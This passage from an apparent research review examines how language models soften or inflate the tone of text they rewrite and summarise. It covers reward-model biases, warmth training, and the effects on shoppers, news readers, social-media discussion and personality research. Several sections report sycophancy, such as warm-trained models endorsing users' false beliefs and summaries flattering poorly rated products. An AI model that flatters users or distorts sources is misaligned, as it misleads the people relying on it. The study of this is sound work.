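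*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten publicly available reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher for this question, but negative words scored higher when "greatest" was changed to "worst". So these reward models mostly scored how well a word answered the question, and did not simply prefer positive words.

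Christian and colleagues also used a search program to find the longer replies that one small reward model scored highest for both kinds of question. The top replies about the worst thing generally scored lower than those about the best thing, and replies that called the question subjective scored well. The researchers suggest that the reward model may avoid negative sentiment even where it is appropriate, but a few searches on one model are weak evidence for that.

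The evidence on agreement with users is firmer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models and found that they favoured agreeable responses about as often as people did. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma when it was guided by a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the reward model still rewarded it. Agreement often comes with a pleasant tone, but a model can also agree with an angry user in angry words.

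Reward models may also lower scores for hostility more than they raise them for cheerfulness. In one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, the lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence, probably because of training against harmful text. In another, they were mostly fragments of computer code. A penalty on hostile words would explain why language models avoid anger more reliably than sadness. The penalty can also be too broad, since some reward models gave very low scores to the names of minority groups, even as answers to the question about the greatest thing.

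### Training a model to be warmer

Some developers make models warm on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. Two passes through this small dataset made all five noticeably warmer.

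The warm models were also more likely to answer incorrectly, by an average of 7.43 percentage points across four tests covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests were 4.9 to 8.6, so the higher range probably describes particular models and conditions.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

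| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested other explanations. The training probably did not damage the models' general abilities, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama 8B on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. The most useful control was "cold" training on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the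 originals' to 13 points lower.

A remaining weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the warm responses, and the rewriting experiments found that a model told to keep the meaning while changing the tone may change both. The researchers compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. If GPT-4o had often softened corrections in the rest of the rewrites, the training examples would have taught agreement directly, and the cold control would not have revealed it.

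Ibrahim and colleagues also tested three of the original models with only an instruction to be warm. Accuracy fell again, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. A warm tone therefore seems to make models agree with users somewhat more, even without new training. The experiments covered answers to questions, so they can't show whether a warm model also changes more facts when it polishes a complaint.

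### Sentiment inside the model

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found directions in these lists that correspond to sentiment. If $h$ is the list at some point in the calculation and $v$ is such a direction, replacing $h$ with $h + cv$ makes the output more positive or more negative, depending on the sign of $c$. Training could therefore shift the sentiment of a model's output without teaching the model anything new.

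Something similar seems to happen with agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads carry the user's stated opinion into the answer. The base model already had this mechanism, and later training strengthened it, with the average effect of the ten strongest early heads rising from 0.051 to 0.116 in the version trained to follow instructions. The heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed.

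In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People doing this task rate gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly. Most of the models rated gains more strongly than losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large wins about +50 and equally large losses about −26.

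The ratings also barely reflected the size of the sum. In the fitted curves, the rated strength of feeling grew with the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. At a power of 0.2, a win ten times as large is rated only 1.6 times as good. But when two of the models rated all the sums in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The stronger response to gains also disappeared in one of these models and reversed in the other. So the strength of feeling a model attaches to an event depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

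One of the ten was a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at −32. Preference training can't have caused that gap. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the positive lean of human language may have contributed, but they treat the result as preliminary because it comes from one base model and an older version of the prompts. Their study measured the models' ratings, which may not match the models' internal directions for sentiment or the tone of their prose.

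### Why praise becomes milder too

In the Warwick experiment, positive tweets became less positive, whereas a preference for pleasant text should make thank-you notes warmer as well as complaints milder.

Suppose the drafts a model might write from one source text have sentiment scores that follow a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward rises in proportion to sentiment $s$, so that $r = ks$, then under the preference-training formula, training raises the average to $m + k\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The complaint and the note rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

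Now suppose that raters like a moderately positive tone best, and that the reward falls off on either side of a score $s_0$, as in $r = -c(s - s_0)^2$. The new average is then

$$m' = b\,m + (1-b)\,s_0, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 + 2c\sigma^2/\beta}$$

Since $b$ is below 1, both texts move towards $s_0$ and the gap shrinks. This is the same equation as in the simple model of repeated rewriting, with $s_0$ as the resting point. With invented values (σ = 0.2, β = 0.25, $k$ = $c$ = 1 and $s_0$ = +0.2), the two kinds of reward give these results:

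| | Complaint | Thank-you note | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.60 | +0.60 | 1.20 |
| Reward for pleasantness | −0.44 | +0.76 | 1.20 |
| Reward for a moderately positive tone | −0.41 | +0.50 | 0.91 |

The complaints are almost identical, so only the notes can distinguish the two explanations. A limit at the top of the scale could keep a very warm note from scoring any warmer, but it wouldn't make the note score cooler.

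Raters may prefer moderation, since a gushing reply can seem insincere. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested showed no sign of this preference, and in at least one case they ranked words such as "love" and "bliss" at or near the top. But they were scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, which invites an extreme answer. Scoring mild, moderate and effusive versions of the same reply would be a better test.

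Training after the base stage can also make a model's tone more negative. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-following versions and found that this later training made Gemma produce more distress-like language. That language was about the model's own supposed state rather than a text such as a customer's letter.

### The pull towards common wording

Raters might also favour familiar wording, whatever its tone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompts. Raters had given both responses in each pair the same mark for correctness, but they tended to find the response with the more predictable wording more helpful. The researchers represent this taste by adding a term to the reward:

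$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \rho(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the text and α is the strength of the taste for familiar wording. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the preference-training formula gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

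When several texts are equally useful, the most familiar one gains at the expense of the rest. The table shows invented probabilities for three ways to word a complaint and three ways to word a thank-you note, with γ = 3:

| Complaint | Thank-you note | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am disappointed" | "I am pleased" | 60% | 89% |
| "I am fed up" | "I am delighted" | 30% | 11% |
| "I am livid" | "I am over the moon" | 10% | 0.4% |

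Both texts lose their strongest wording, and this neutralisation can happen without anyone preferring a neutral tone. But the explanation requires the mild wording to be the most likely in its context, such as a letter to a shop. Dodds and colleagues found that very positive and very negative words make up about the same share of common words as of rare ones, so a preference for common words alone would not dampen tone. It seems reasonable to assume that mild wording is the most likely in letters, but less so in tweets, where strong language is common.

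Reward models also favor familiar words to some extent. Most of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested gave common words higher scores. When the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in eight models for the "worst thing" question, but in only two for the "best thing" question.

But raters' preferences may not be the main cause of predictable writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models from the base stage through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They had the models write very short stories at each stage, and used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each word was. One family's stories became 9.2% less surprising and the other's 24.9%. Nearly all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models imitated example responses, and preference training added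 nothing. When the same models judged pairs of stories, training hardly increased their preference for the more predictable one.

Other research points to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers, while preference training reduced it. Both results can be true, because a model could write several different stories that are each predictable. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's later training data, an unusually direct case of imitation.

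Fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were too varied to begin with, and that supervised fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target whether it started too high or too low. The effect depended on the model and the examples. If the examples are all calm, helpful answers, a model will probably learn to write calmly.

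### A learned formal register

Calm, helpful answers also have a register, a style suited to a particular situation. A model that has learned to write like a polite professional will remove capitals, slang and exclamation marks from praise as much as from complaints.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers some support. It compared a base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the version trained to follow instructions. On two main measures of style, the versions differed mostly in fiction, such as humour, mysteries and romance, while press and academic texts stayed fairly stable. This is the pattern to expect if training teaches a register that press and academic texts already resemble. Of all the models tested, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, which fits the finding that base models' replies on social media were the hardest to tell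 from people's.

Reward models can reinforce a model's habitual tone. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that they tended to score texts in African American Language lower than matching texts in mainstream English. They were also about 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's preferences for the African American Language texts. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, and vague wording can weaken both praise and criticism. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models slightly favour the styles of particular language models. This preference accounted for about 1% of the variation in their rankings of responses on average, but it could help one model's habits spread to the next.

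A professional register can include plenty of emotional words. Polite phrases such as "I was disappointed" and "I would appreciate" would explain how student essays gained positive and negative words while angry tweets became milder. But a professional register doesn't explain why GPT-4o was so much more approving than human authors in academic prose, which is already formal. There the model seems to have added the encouraging tone of a helpful assistant, which a preference for pleasant text explains better.

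## What altered tone does to readers

A shop manager who receives a softened complaint may put it at the bottom of the pile, or may still see at once that the customer is angry. Entman cautions that a frame need not influence its audience, so researchers have to measure the effect on readers separately from the change in tone. Experiments with product reviews and news show that tone can change people's judgements. The size of the effect depends on how extreme the change in tone is and on what else people read.

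### Product summaries that turned positive

Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people online and showed them either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or summaries of reviews written by language models. According to UC San Diego, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

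Alessa and colleagues and the university's press office both say people were "32% more likely" to buy, which understates the difference between 84% and 52%. That difference is 32 percentage points, but the relative increase is 60%, based on the shares of 83.7% and 52.3% given in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

But the researchers used only summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and those made up only about 4% of the review summaries in their preprint. If they raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average rise across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. Even that may be too high, because a larger share of summaries turned positive reviews neutral, which could put buyers off.

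ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, only one of which had a positively shifted summary. If so, 52% is about what random choice would produce. The 84% would then show that a flattering summary can influence which manufacturer's product people choose, but not that it can persuade them to buy something they would otherwise have gone without.

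The statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78. With two groups of equal size, that implies roughly 690 choices, or ten per person. A simple chi-squared test treats those as the choices of 690 different people. The gap is so large, though, that it would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

A more serious weakness is that no participant read a summary faithful to the original review's tone. A short, tidy paragraph may appeal to shoppers more than a rambling review with the same tone, so some of the 32 points could come from the shortening. The experiment also tested only large changes of tone. Alessa and colleagues agreed with a peer reviewer that nobody yet knows how the effect on buyers grows with the size of the change.

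### When shoppers also read the reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois separated tone from content and let people see both sources. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had 278 people judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of garbage bags.

Participants rated each product three times. They first saw its title, picture and description from Amazon, and rated on five-point scales how they felt about it and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Next, some read an AI summary of the reviews while others read four actual reviews, and everyone rated the product again. They then read the source they had not yet seen and rated the product a third time. The change in ratings after each source measures how much it influenced them.

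The reviews were real, with two five-star and two four-star reviews in the positive set and two one-star and two two-star reviews in the negative set. For the summaries, the researchers took Amazon's text and reversed its judgements by hand. In one version customers "praise" the camera's picture quality, and in the other they "raise concerns" about it. Both versions cover the same features in the same order, so any difference in their effect comes from the judgements. However, real summaries are usually more measured.

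On average, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in the direction of its own tone, and their intention to buy by 0.61. The regression coefficients that Wang and colleagues report imply very different shifts for different summaries:

| Summary | Shift in attitude | Shift in intention to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, read before the reviews | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Negative, read after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.56 |
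| Positive, read before the reviews | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Positive, read after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.21 |

When people read the summary first, a negative summary changed their attitude about five times as much as a positive one. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. Sellers write flattering descriptions, so the first ratings were probably above the midpoint and had more room to fall than to rise. Even so, the result suggests that a model changes a shopper's mind more by removing criticism than by adding praise.

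When the AI summary contradicted the reviews, people tended to side with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had expected. In those cases, people changed 77.5% of their attitude ratings after reading the reviews and 53.8% after reading the summary. Disagreement between the sources increased the reviews' effect on ratings by 0.67 points and the summary's by only 0.08. Some increase is inevitable, because people have little reason to change their rating when the second source agrees with the first. But each source came second for some participants, so this doesn't explain why the increase was so much larger for the reviews.

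The order of reading mattered mostly for the summaries. Wang and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which the first source sets a judgement that later information shifts only partly. Anchoring was much stronger when people read the reviews first. A summary then changed their judgement little, while people who started with a summary still changed theirs after reading the reviews.

A misleading summary does the most harm to people who read nothing else. Amazon places its summary above the reviews, and Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on links. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that stressed either the harms or the benefits of publicly debated issues. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies all shifted in the direction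 of the summary. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

Readers may not notice how AI summaries influence them. Participants in *First Impressions* ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although it had influenced them more than the reviews did in 27–28%. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Surveys that ask people whether summaries affect them probably understate the effect.

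### News in a neutral or extreme tone

The evidence on tone is weaker for news. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite political news articles with either neutral or extreme sentiment and either balanced or one-sided framing. About 45 people read each of the four versions, and another 45 read the original. They rated the article's trustworthiness and bias, and their own emotional reaction.

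According to the paper's abstract, extreme sentiment made readers feel worse and trust the article less. It even made balanced articles seem more biased. Khatiwada and colleagues link this to the hostile media effect, in which partisans see balanced coverage as slanted against their side. Strong wording may make the other side's arguments stand out more.

According to the paper's introduction, however, sentiment changed little and framing mattered more. The sample may have been too small to settle the question. With 90 readers for each tone, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, while a comparison of two single versions needs a difference of about 0.6 for the same chance. Smaller effects would show up in some measures but not others. The models also dropped quotations from some articles, which the researchers had not intended, and readers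 may trust an article less without quotations, whatever its tone.

The experiment also tested disclosure. Participants seem to have rated the rewritten article first, then learned that a language model had altered it and seen the original. Their trust rose modestly, and they did not find the article less fair or credible. But if everyone saw the original when they learned of the change, the rise can't be credited to disclosure alone, because being able to check the original may have reassured them.

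Language models calm the news more often than they inflame it, as Xia and colleagues found with browser summaries. If extreme wording lowers trust, a calm summary could make readers trust an inflammatory article more than if they had read it themselves.

A summary can influence opinion without strong wording or factual errors. Karell and Davidson ran a preregistered experiment with 1,912 participants to test whether AI-written summaries of history affect social and political opinions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the summaries subtly influenced opinions, even when the facts were accurate and the question to the chatbot was neutral.

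### Making a divided discussion look balanced

Summaries of online discussions can also give a false impression of how many people hold each view. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed simulated threads on political topics to 144 people. Some saw a written summary of the discussion, and some saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

The written summaries made polarised threads seem balanced, and readers changed their opinions less. The percentages instead made people conform to the majority more than the comments alone did.

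Summaries often take the form "some think X, while others think Y", which may explain why they make opinion look evenly split. Suppose 40 commenters angrily oppose a new cycle lane and 10 mildly support it. The summary "Some residents worry about parking, while others welcome safer streets" gives each side half a sentence and removes the anger. Each half is accurate, but a reader can't tell that opponents outnumber supporters four to one.

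It is less clear whether this harms the reader. Someone who resists a vocal majority may be thinking independently, and the percentages, though accurate, made people follow the majority. But a reader who wants to know what the neighbours think gets a wrong answer from the written summary.

Summaries can also change what people write. In two preregistered experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues found that AI summaries raised the quality of comments without systematically making them more toxic, but also reduced engagement (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, 2026).

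Liu and Zhang (2026) studied whether AI summaries on Weibo, a large Chinese social media site, affected public mood. They found that the system favoured positive posts when selecting which to summarise, and then wrote summaries more positive than those posts. Yet the summaries did not significantly change the sentiment of later public posts. One possible reason is that people on Weibo also see the posts themselves, and *First Impressions* suggests that original text can outweigh a summary. The effect may also have been too small to detect among other influences on public mood.

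### Sales and labels on real shopping sites

Shopping sites provide evidence from real purchases, unlike experiments with imaginary shopping. In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang tracked 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024, before and after AI summaries launched in August 2023. They compared changes in sales between products that received a summary and those that did not, and found that summaries increased purchases.

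The increase was larger for products with higher average ratings, products whose ratings varied more, and products that buyers can judge before purchase. It was smallest for products with a middling number of reviews and larger for those with fewer or more.

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Wang and Wang estimated them from each product's sales rank. This could exaggerate the effect, because when products with summaries climb the ranking, others must fall even if their sales haven't changed. Sellers could not choose whether to have a summary, as Wang and Wang point out, but Amazon could, and it may have started with products whose sales were already growing.

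They also did not measure tone. Shoppers may have bought more because the summaries were too positive, or because a paragraph is easier to read than 500 reviews. The stronger effect for highly rated products fits both explanations, since an accurate summary of a good product is full of praise.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment that varied the content of summaries on a car-selling website in Asia. The researchers randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no summary. The others saw either a balanced summary, with strengths and weaknesses, or one with strengths only. Each kind came without a label, with a label crediting a human editor, or with a label saying that AI had generated it.

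The table gives the share of cases in which a user who viewed a car asked for a dealer appointment or bought the car. The average car cost about $62,000, so purchases were rare.

| Summary | Label | Appointments | Purchases | Number of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | 0.09% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 0.10% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 2.41% | 0.14% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 0.05% | 38 |
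| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 0.12% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 2.70% | 0.16% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 0.12% | 87 |

Without a label, the summary that omitted every weakness led to 85 purchases and the balanced one to 70, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI label, the difference was much larger, 87 to 38. Across all three labels, strengths-only summaries led to 282 purchases and balanced ones to 205. So a one-sided summary can increase real purchases, but most of the increase here came from the groups with the AI label.

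The AI label on a balanced summary raised appointments but cut purchases by nearly half. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has processed many reviews, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. The strengths would then persuade them to talk to a dealer, and the weaknesses would worry them when they are about to pay. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not record what buyers were thinking.

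Choi and colleagues warn that compulsory AI labels could hurt shopping platforms. Fewer sales are not necessarily bad for customers, though, because some of the people who did not buy may have avoided a car that was expensive to buy and maintain. The label also did not protect people from a one-sided summary, since the strengths-only version sold about as many cars with the label as without it.

### Whether an inflated summary could count as deception

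In 1983, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, defined a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Quan and Shen argue that AI review summaries may meet this test, because the TripAdvisor summaries they studied scored higher than the reviews, and the gap was largest for poorly rated hotels.

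Quan and Shen also argue that summaries affect competition if they improve the image of bad hotels more than that of good ones. Hotels then look more alike and the worst gain the most, whereas travellers could still tell which hotels were better if every summary were equally flattering. Quan and Shen compare the uneven case with economists' "lemons problem", in which buyers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, and good sellers suffer.

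Materiality has the best support of the three parts of the test. The buying experiment, *First Impressions* and the car website experiment all show that the content or tone of a summary can change people's choices. A regulator would still want evidence from the product in question, because the first two experiments used extreme or hand-reversed summaries and imaginary purchases, and the third compared balanced summaries with ones that left out every weakness.

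The evidence that summaries are likely to mislead is weaker. Quan and Shen acknowledge that they studied one platform at one point in time and relied on VADER, whose scoring could produce most or all of the gap even if the summaries were faithful. A higher sentiment score also doesn't show that readers believe anything false. A regulator would need to show that summaries give readers a wrong idea of the hotel, for instance that guests rarely complained about the noise when a third of them did.

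The reasonable consumer sees more than the summary. A 2.5-star rating beside a cheerful paragraph is a clear warning, and the reviews are further down the page. According to figures Quan and Shen cite, up to 98% of consumers read reviews before buying, and 58% of US adults use AI summaries when they search online. The first figure could help a platform's defence, because people who read the reviews can correct for a misleading summary. The second is about search engines, so it doesn't show how many travellers rely on a hotel summary alone.

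Quan and Shen doubt that a platform could solve the problem just by labeling its summaries "AI-generated", and the car experiment supports them. Readers can tell from the label that AI wrote the summary, but not that complaints are missing.

One experiment could address most of these gaps. Researchers could show some travellers a hotel's page as the site displays it, with the summary, stars and reviews, and show others the same page without the summary. Both groups would estimate how many guests in ten had been unhappy and decide whether to book. If the travellers who saw the summary gave estimates further below the true number and were more likely to book, the FTC would have direct evidence on all three parts of its test.

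## What altered tone does to research and institutional judgements

Researchers, companies and public agencies often treat large collections of text as measurements. Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Change Sentiment on Twitter*, scored tweets from 2008 to 2014 that contained the word "climate", and called the result an "unsolicited public opinion poll". Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment* mentions that others have used online posts to predict stock prices and judge service quality. Psychologists infer personality from essays, and health agencies study replies to their announcements to learn what worries people. All of these uses depend on the wording reflecting the person who wrote it.

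### Small shifts in large samples

Suppose a shop scores 10,000 customer messages for positivity, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average then has a typical chance error of 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. If a language model has made every message 0.02 points more positive, the change is too small to notice when comparing one message with its original, but it moves the average by four times its chance error. Collecting more messages makes this worse, because it reduces the chance error without reducing the shift.

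A shift in tone distorts most comparisons only if it affects some texts more than others, because an equal shift would cancel out. Suppose that complaints to the shop have always averaged −0.6, and that a model moves each complaint it rewrites to −0.2. If the share of customers who use a model rises from zero to 30%, the average rises to −0.48. The manager will conclude that the service has improved, although the customers are as angry as before.

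Uneven softening can also create a difference between averages that were equal. For example, a model might keep 80% of a positive score but only 50% of a negative one. Suppose half the posts in one town score +0.6 and half score −0.6, while every post in another town scores 0. Both towns average 0, but after rewriting, the divided town averages +0.09 and seems happier.

Investors' forums could mislead analysts in a similar way. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared a model's replies to posts on Reddit's wallstreetbets forum with the replies people had written. The model's replies were consistently more optimistic about prices. Telling the model to answer as a professional investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If such replies became common on the forum, a program that measured investors' mood would show rising optimism even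 if investors' views hadn't changed.

### The pandemic and climate tweets

The Warwick team whose model neutralised 50,000 climate tweets also repeated a published study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected the sentiment of tweets about climate change, first with the original tweets and then with the model's paraphrases. According to Maddox, several relationships kept their direction, some effects became weaker, and the statistical significance of certain factors changed. ScienceBlog calls the results "notably different". Neither account names the factors or gives coefficients, so it is hard to say whether the paraphrases would have changed a reader's view of the pandemic's effect.

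Weaker effects are what neutralisation should produce. If rewriting turns a score $s$ into $a + bs$, as in the simple model of repeated rewriting, every difference between groups shrinks to $b$ times its size. But the random variation between tweets shrinks by the same factor, so neutralisation of this kind can't change statistical significance. Something else must have happened too. Perhaps the model softened some kinds of tweets more than others, or its paraphrases added random variation of their own. In the latter case, an effect's $t$-value (its size divided by its standard error) becomes

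$$t' = \frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2 / (b^2\sigma^2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original scores that the study's factors leave unexplained, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the variation that paraphrasing adds. With invented values of $b$ = 0.7, $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $\sigma_e$ = 0.25, a $t$-value of 2.2 falls to 1.8. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so this effect would disappear from the list of findings. A $t$-value of 10 would fall to 8.1, and nobody would care. A change in significance can therefore sound more dramatic than it is, and it mostly threatens findings that were fragile already.

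The reanalysis replaced every tweet, so it overstates the problem for any collection in which only some people used a model. But it may understate the problem for researchers who study change since 2022, because it put all the tweets through the same process, whereas real users of AI differ from non-users and their number has grown over time.

Researchers can't avoid text altered by language models by paying people for new text. ScienceBlog, citing the Warwick paper, reports an estimate that 33–46% of workers hired for text annotation use language models.

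### More uniform style is not the same as flatter emotion

The largest study of how AI affects text as evidence is mostly about style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. About 778,000 of the texts are Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The researchers scored each of these for writing complexity by averaging five measures, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words.

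None of the five measures registers emotion. "I am delighted with this lamp" and "I am disgusted with this lamp" would get the same score. Sourati and colleagues found that complexity scores had become more alike since the launch of ChatGPT. This finding shows that people's writing was becoming more uniform, but it is not direct evidence of how much feeling the writing expressed.

Variability fell gradually in all three collections after ChatGPT appeared, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) repeats the researchers' statement that variability dropped sharply at the launch before this gradual fall, but the sharp drop was statistically significant only in the local news. Local news was also the only collection in which the amount of AI writing did not predict later changes in variability. Few reporters can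 have adopted ChatGPT in its first weeks, so the drop in local news may well have another cause.

An experiment gives better evidence. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, under instructions such as "rephrase" or "improve clarity". They report significant falls of 21–50% in the variance of complexity, equivalent to falls of 11–29% in standard deviation. However, the variance rose by 23% in at least one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. All three models are now old, and newer ones could behave differently.

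### Inferring traits from edited text

Psychologists have long used writing to study personality, and Sourati and colleagues tested whether this still works after a model has edited the text. They used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays with personality questionnaires, reactions to news stories by 57 people who had taken an empathy test, and Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had answered questions about their moral values. They trained classifiers to predict the writers' traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to the edited versions. The table gives the average F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of their advantage over guessing the classifiers lost after editing.

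| Trait | Original text | Edited text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Sourati and colleagues report an average decline of 6 points and conclude that the classifiers still performed well above chance. The decline looks small only because the classifiers were not very accurate to begin with. Editing removed between a third and half of their predictive ability for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

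The errors were also systematic. After editing, the classifiers more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats and younger speakers as older ones, and more often rated authors as low in empathy. A researcher who trusted these predictions would conclude that the authors were more Democratic, older and less empathetic than they really were.

Still, a classifier trained only on unedited writing is at a disadvantage with edited writing, regardless of how much information about the writer remains. Retraining the classifiers on edited texts might recover part of the loss. The table therefore shows how far existing tools fail, but it probably overstates how much evidence of a person's traits editing destroys.

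In the last part of their study, Sourati and colleagues checked whether known links between particular words and traits survived editing. In the examples they highlight, positive emotion words remained linked to extraversion and agreeableness, but negative emotion words lost their significant links to both traits and to conscientiousness. In the Congress speeches, the gap between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. This fits the Warwick finding that models soften negative text more than positive text.

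Other "lost" links barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and that between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. The paper gives the same confidence interval for both lower figures, and that interval is too wide for samples of more than 2,300 and 3,600 texts. By the usual formula, both lower correlations would still be significant unless the researchers applied a strict correction for the number of tests.

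Sourati and colleagues warn that editing by language models could make depression and suicidal thoughts harder to detect in people's writing. They did not test this, but their closest result is mildly reassuring. People who score high on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, tend to use more negative emotion words, and editing barely changed that correlation (0.190 before, 0.199 after).

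A screening test can fail even when a correlation stays the same. Suppose a program flags anyone whose messages contain more than 3% negative words, and a model removes 30% of everybody's negative words. The ranking of people doesn't change, so the correlation doesn't either. But someone who wrote 4% negative words now writes 2.8%, and the program no longer flags them.

### Peer reviews at a machine learning conference

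Institutions also base decisions on what people write for them. Scientific conferences, for example, use written reviews and scores to decide which papers to accept. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers for which an AI-text detector had classed one review as entirely human-written and another as entirely AI-written.

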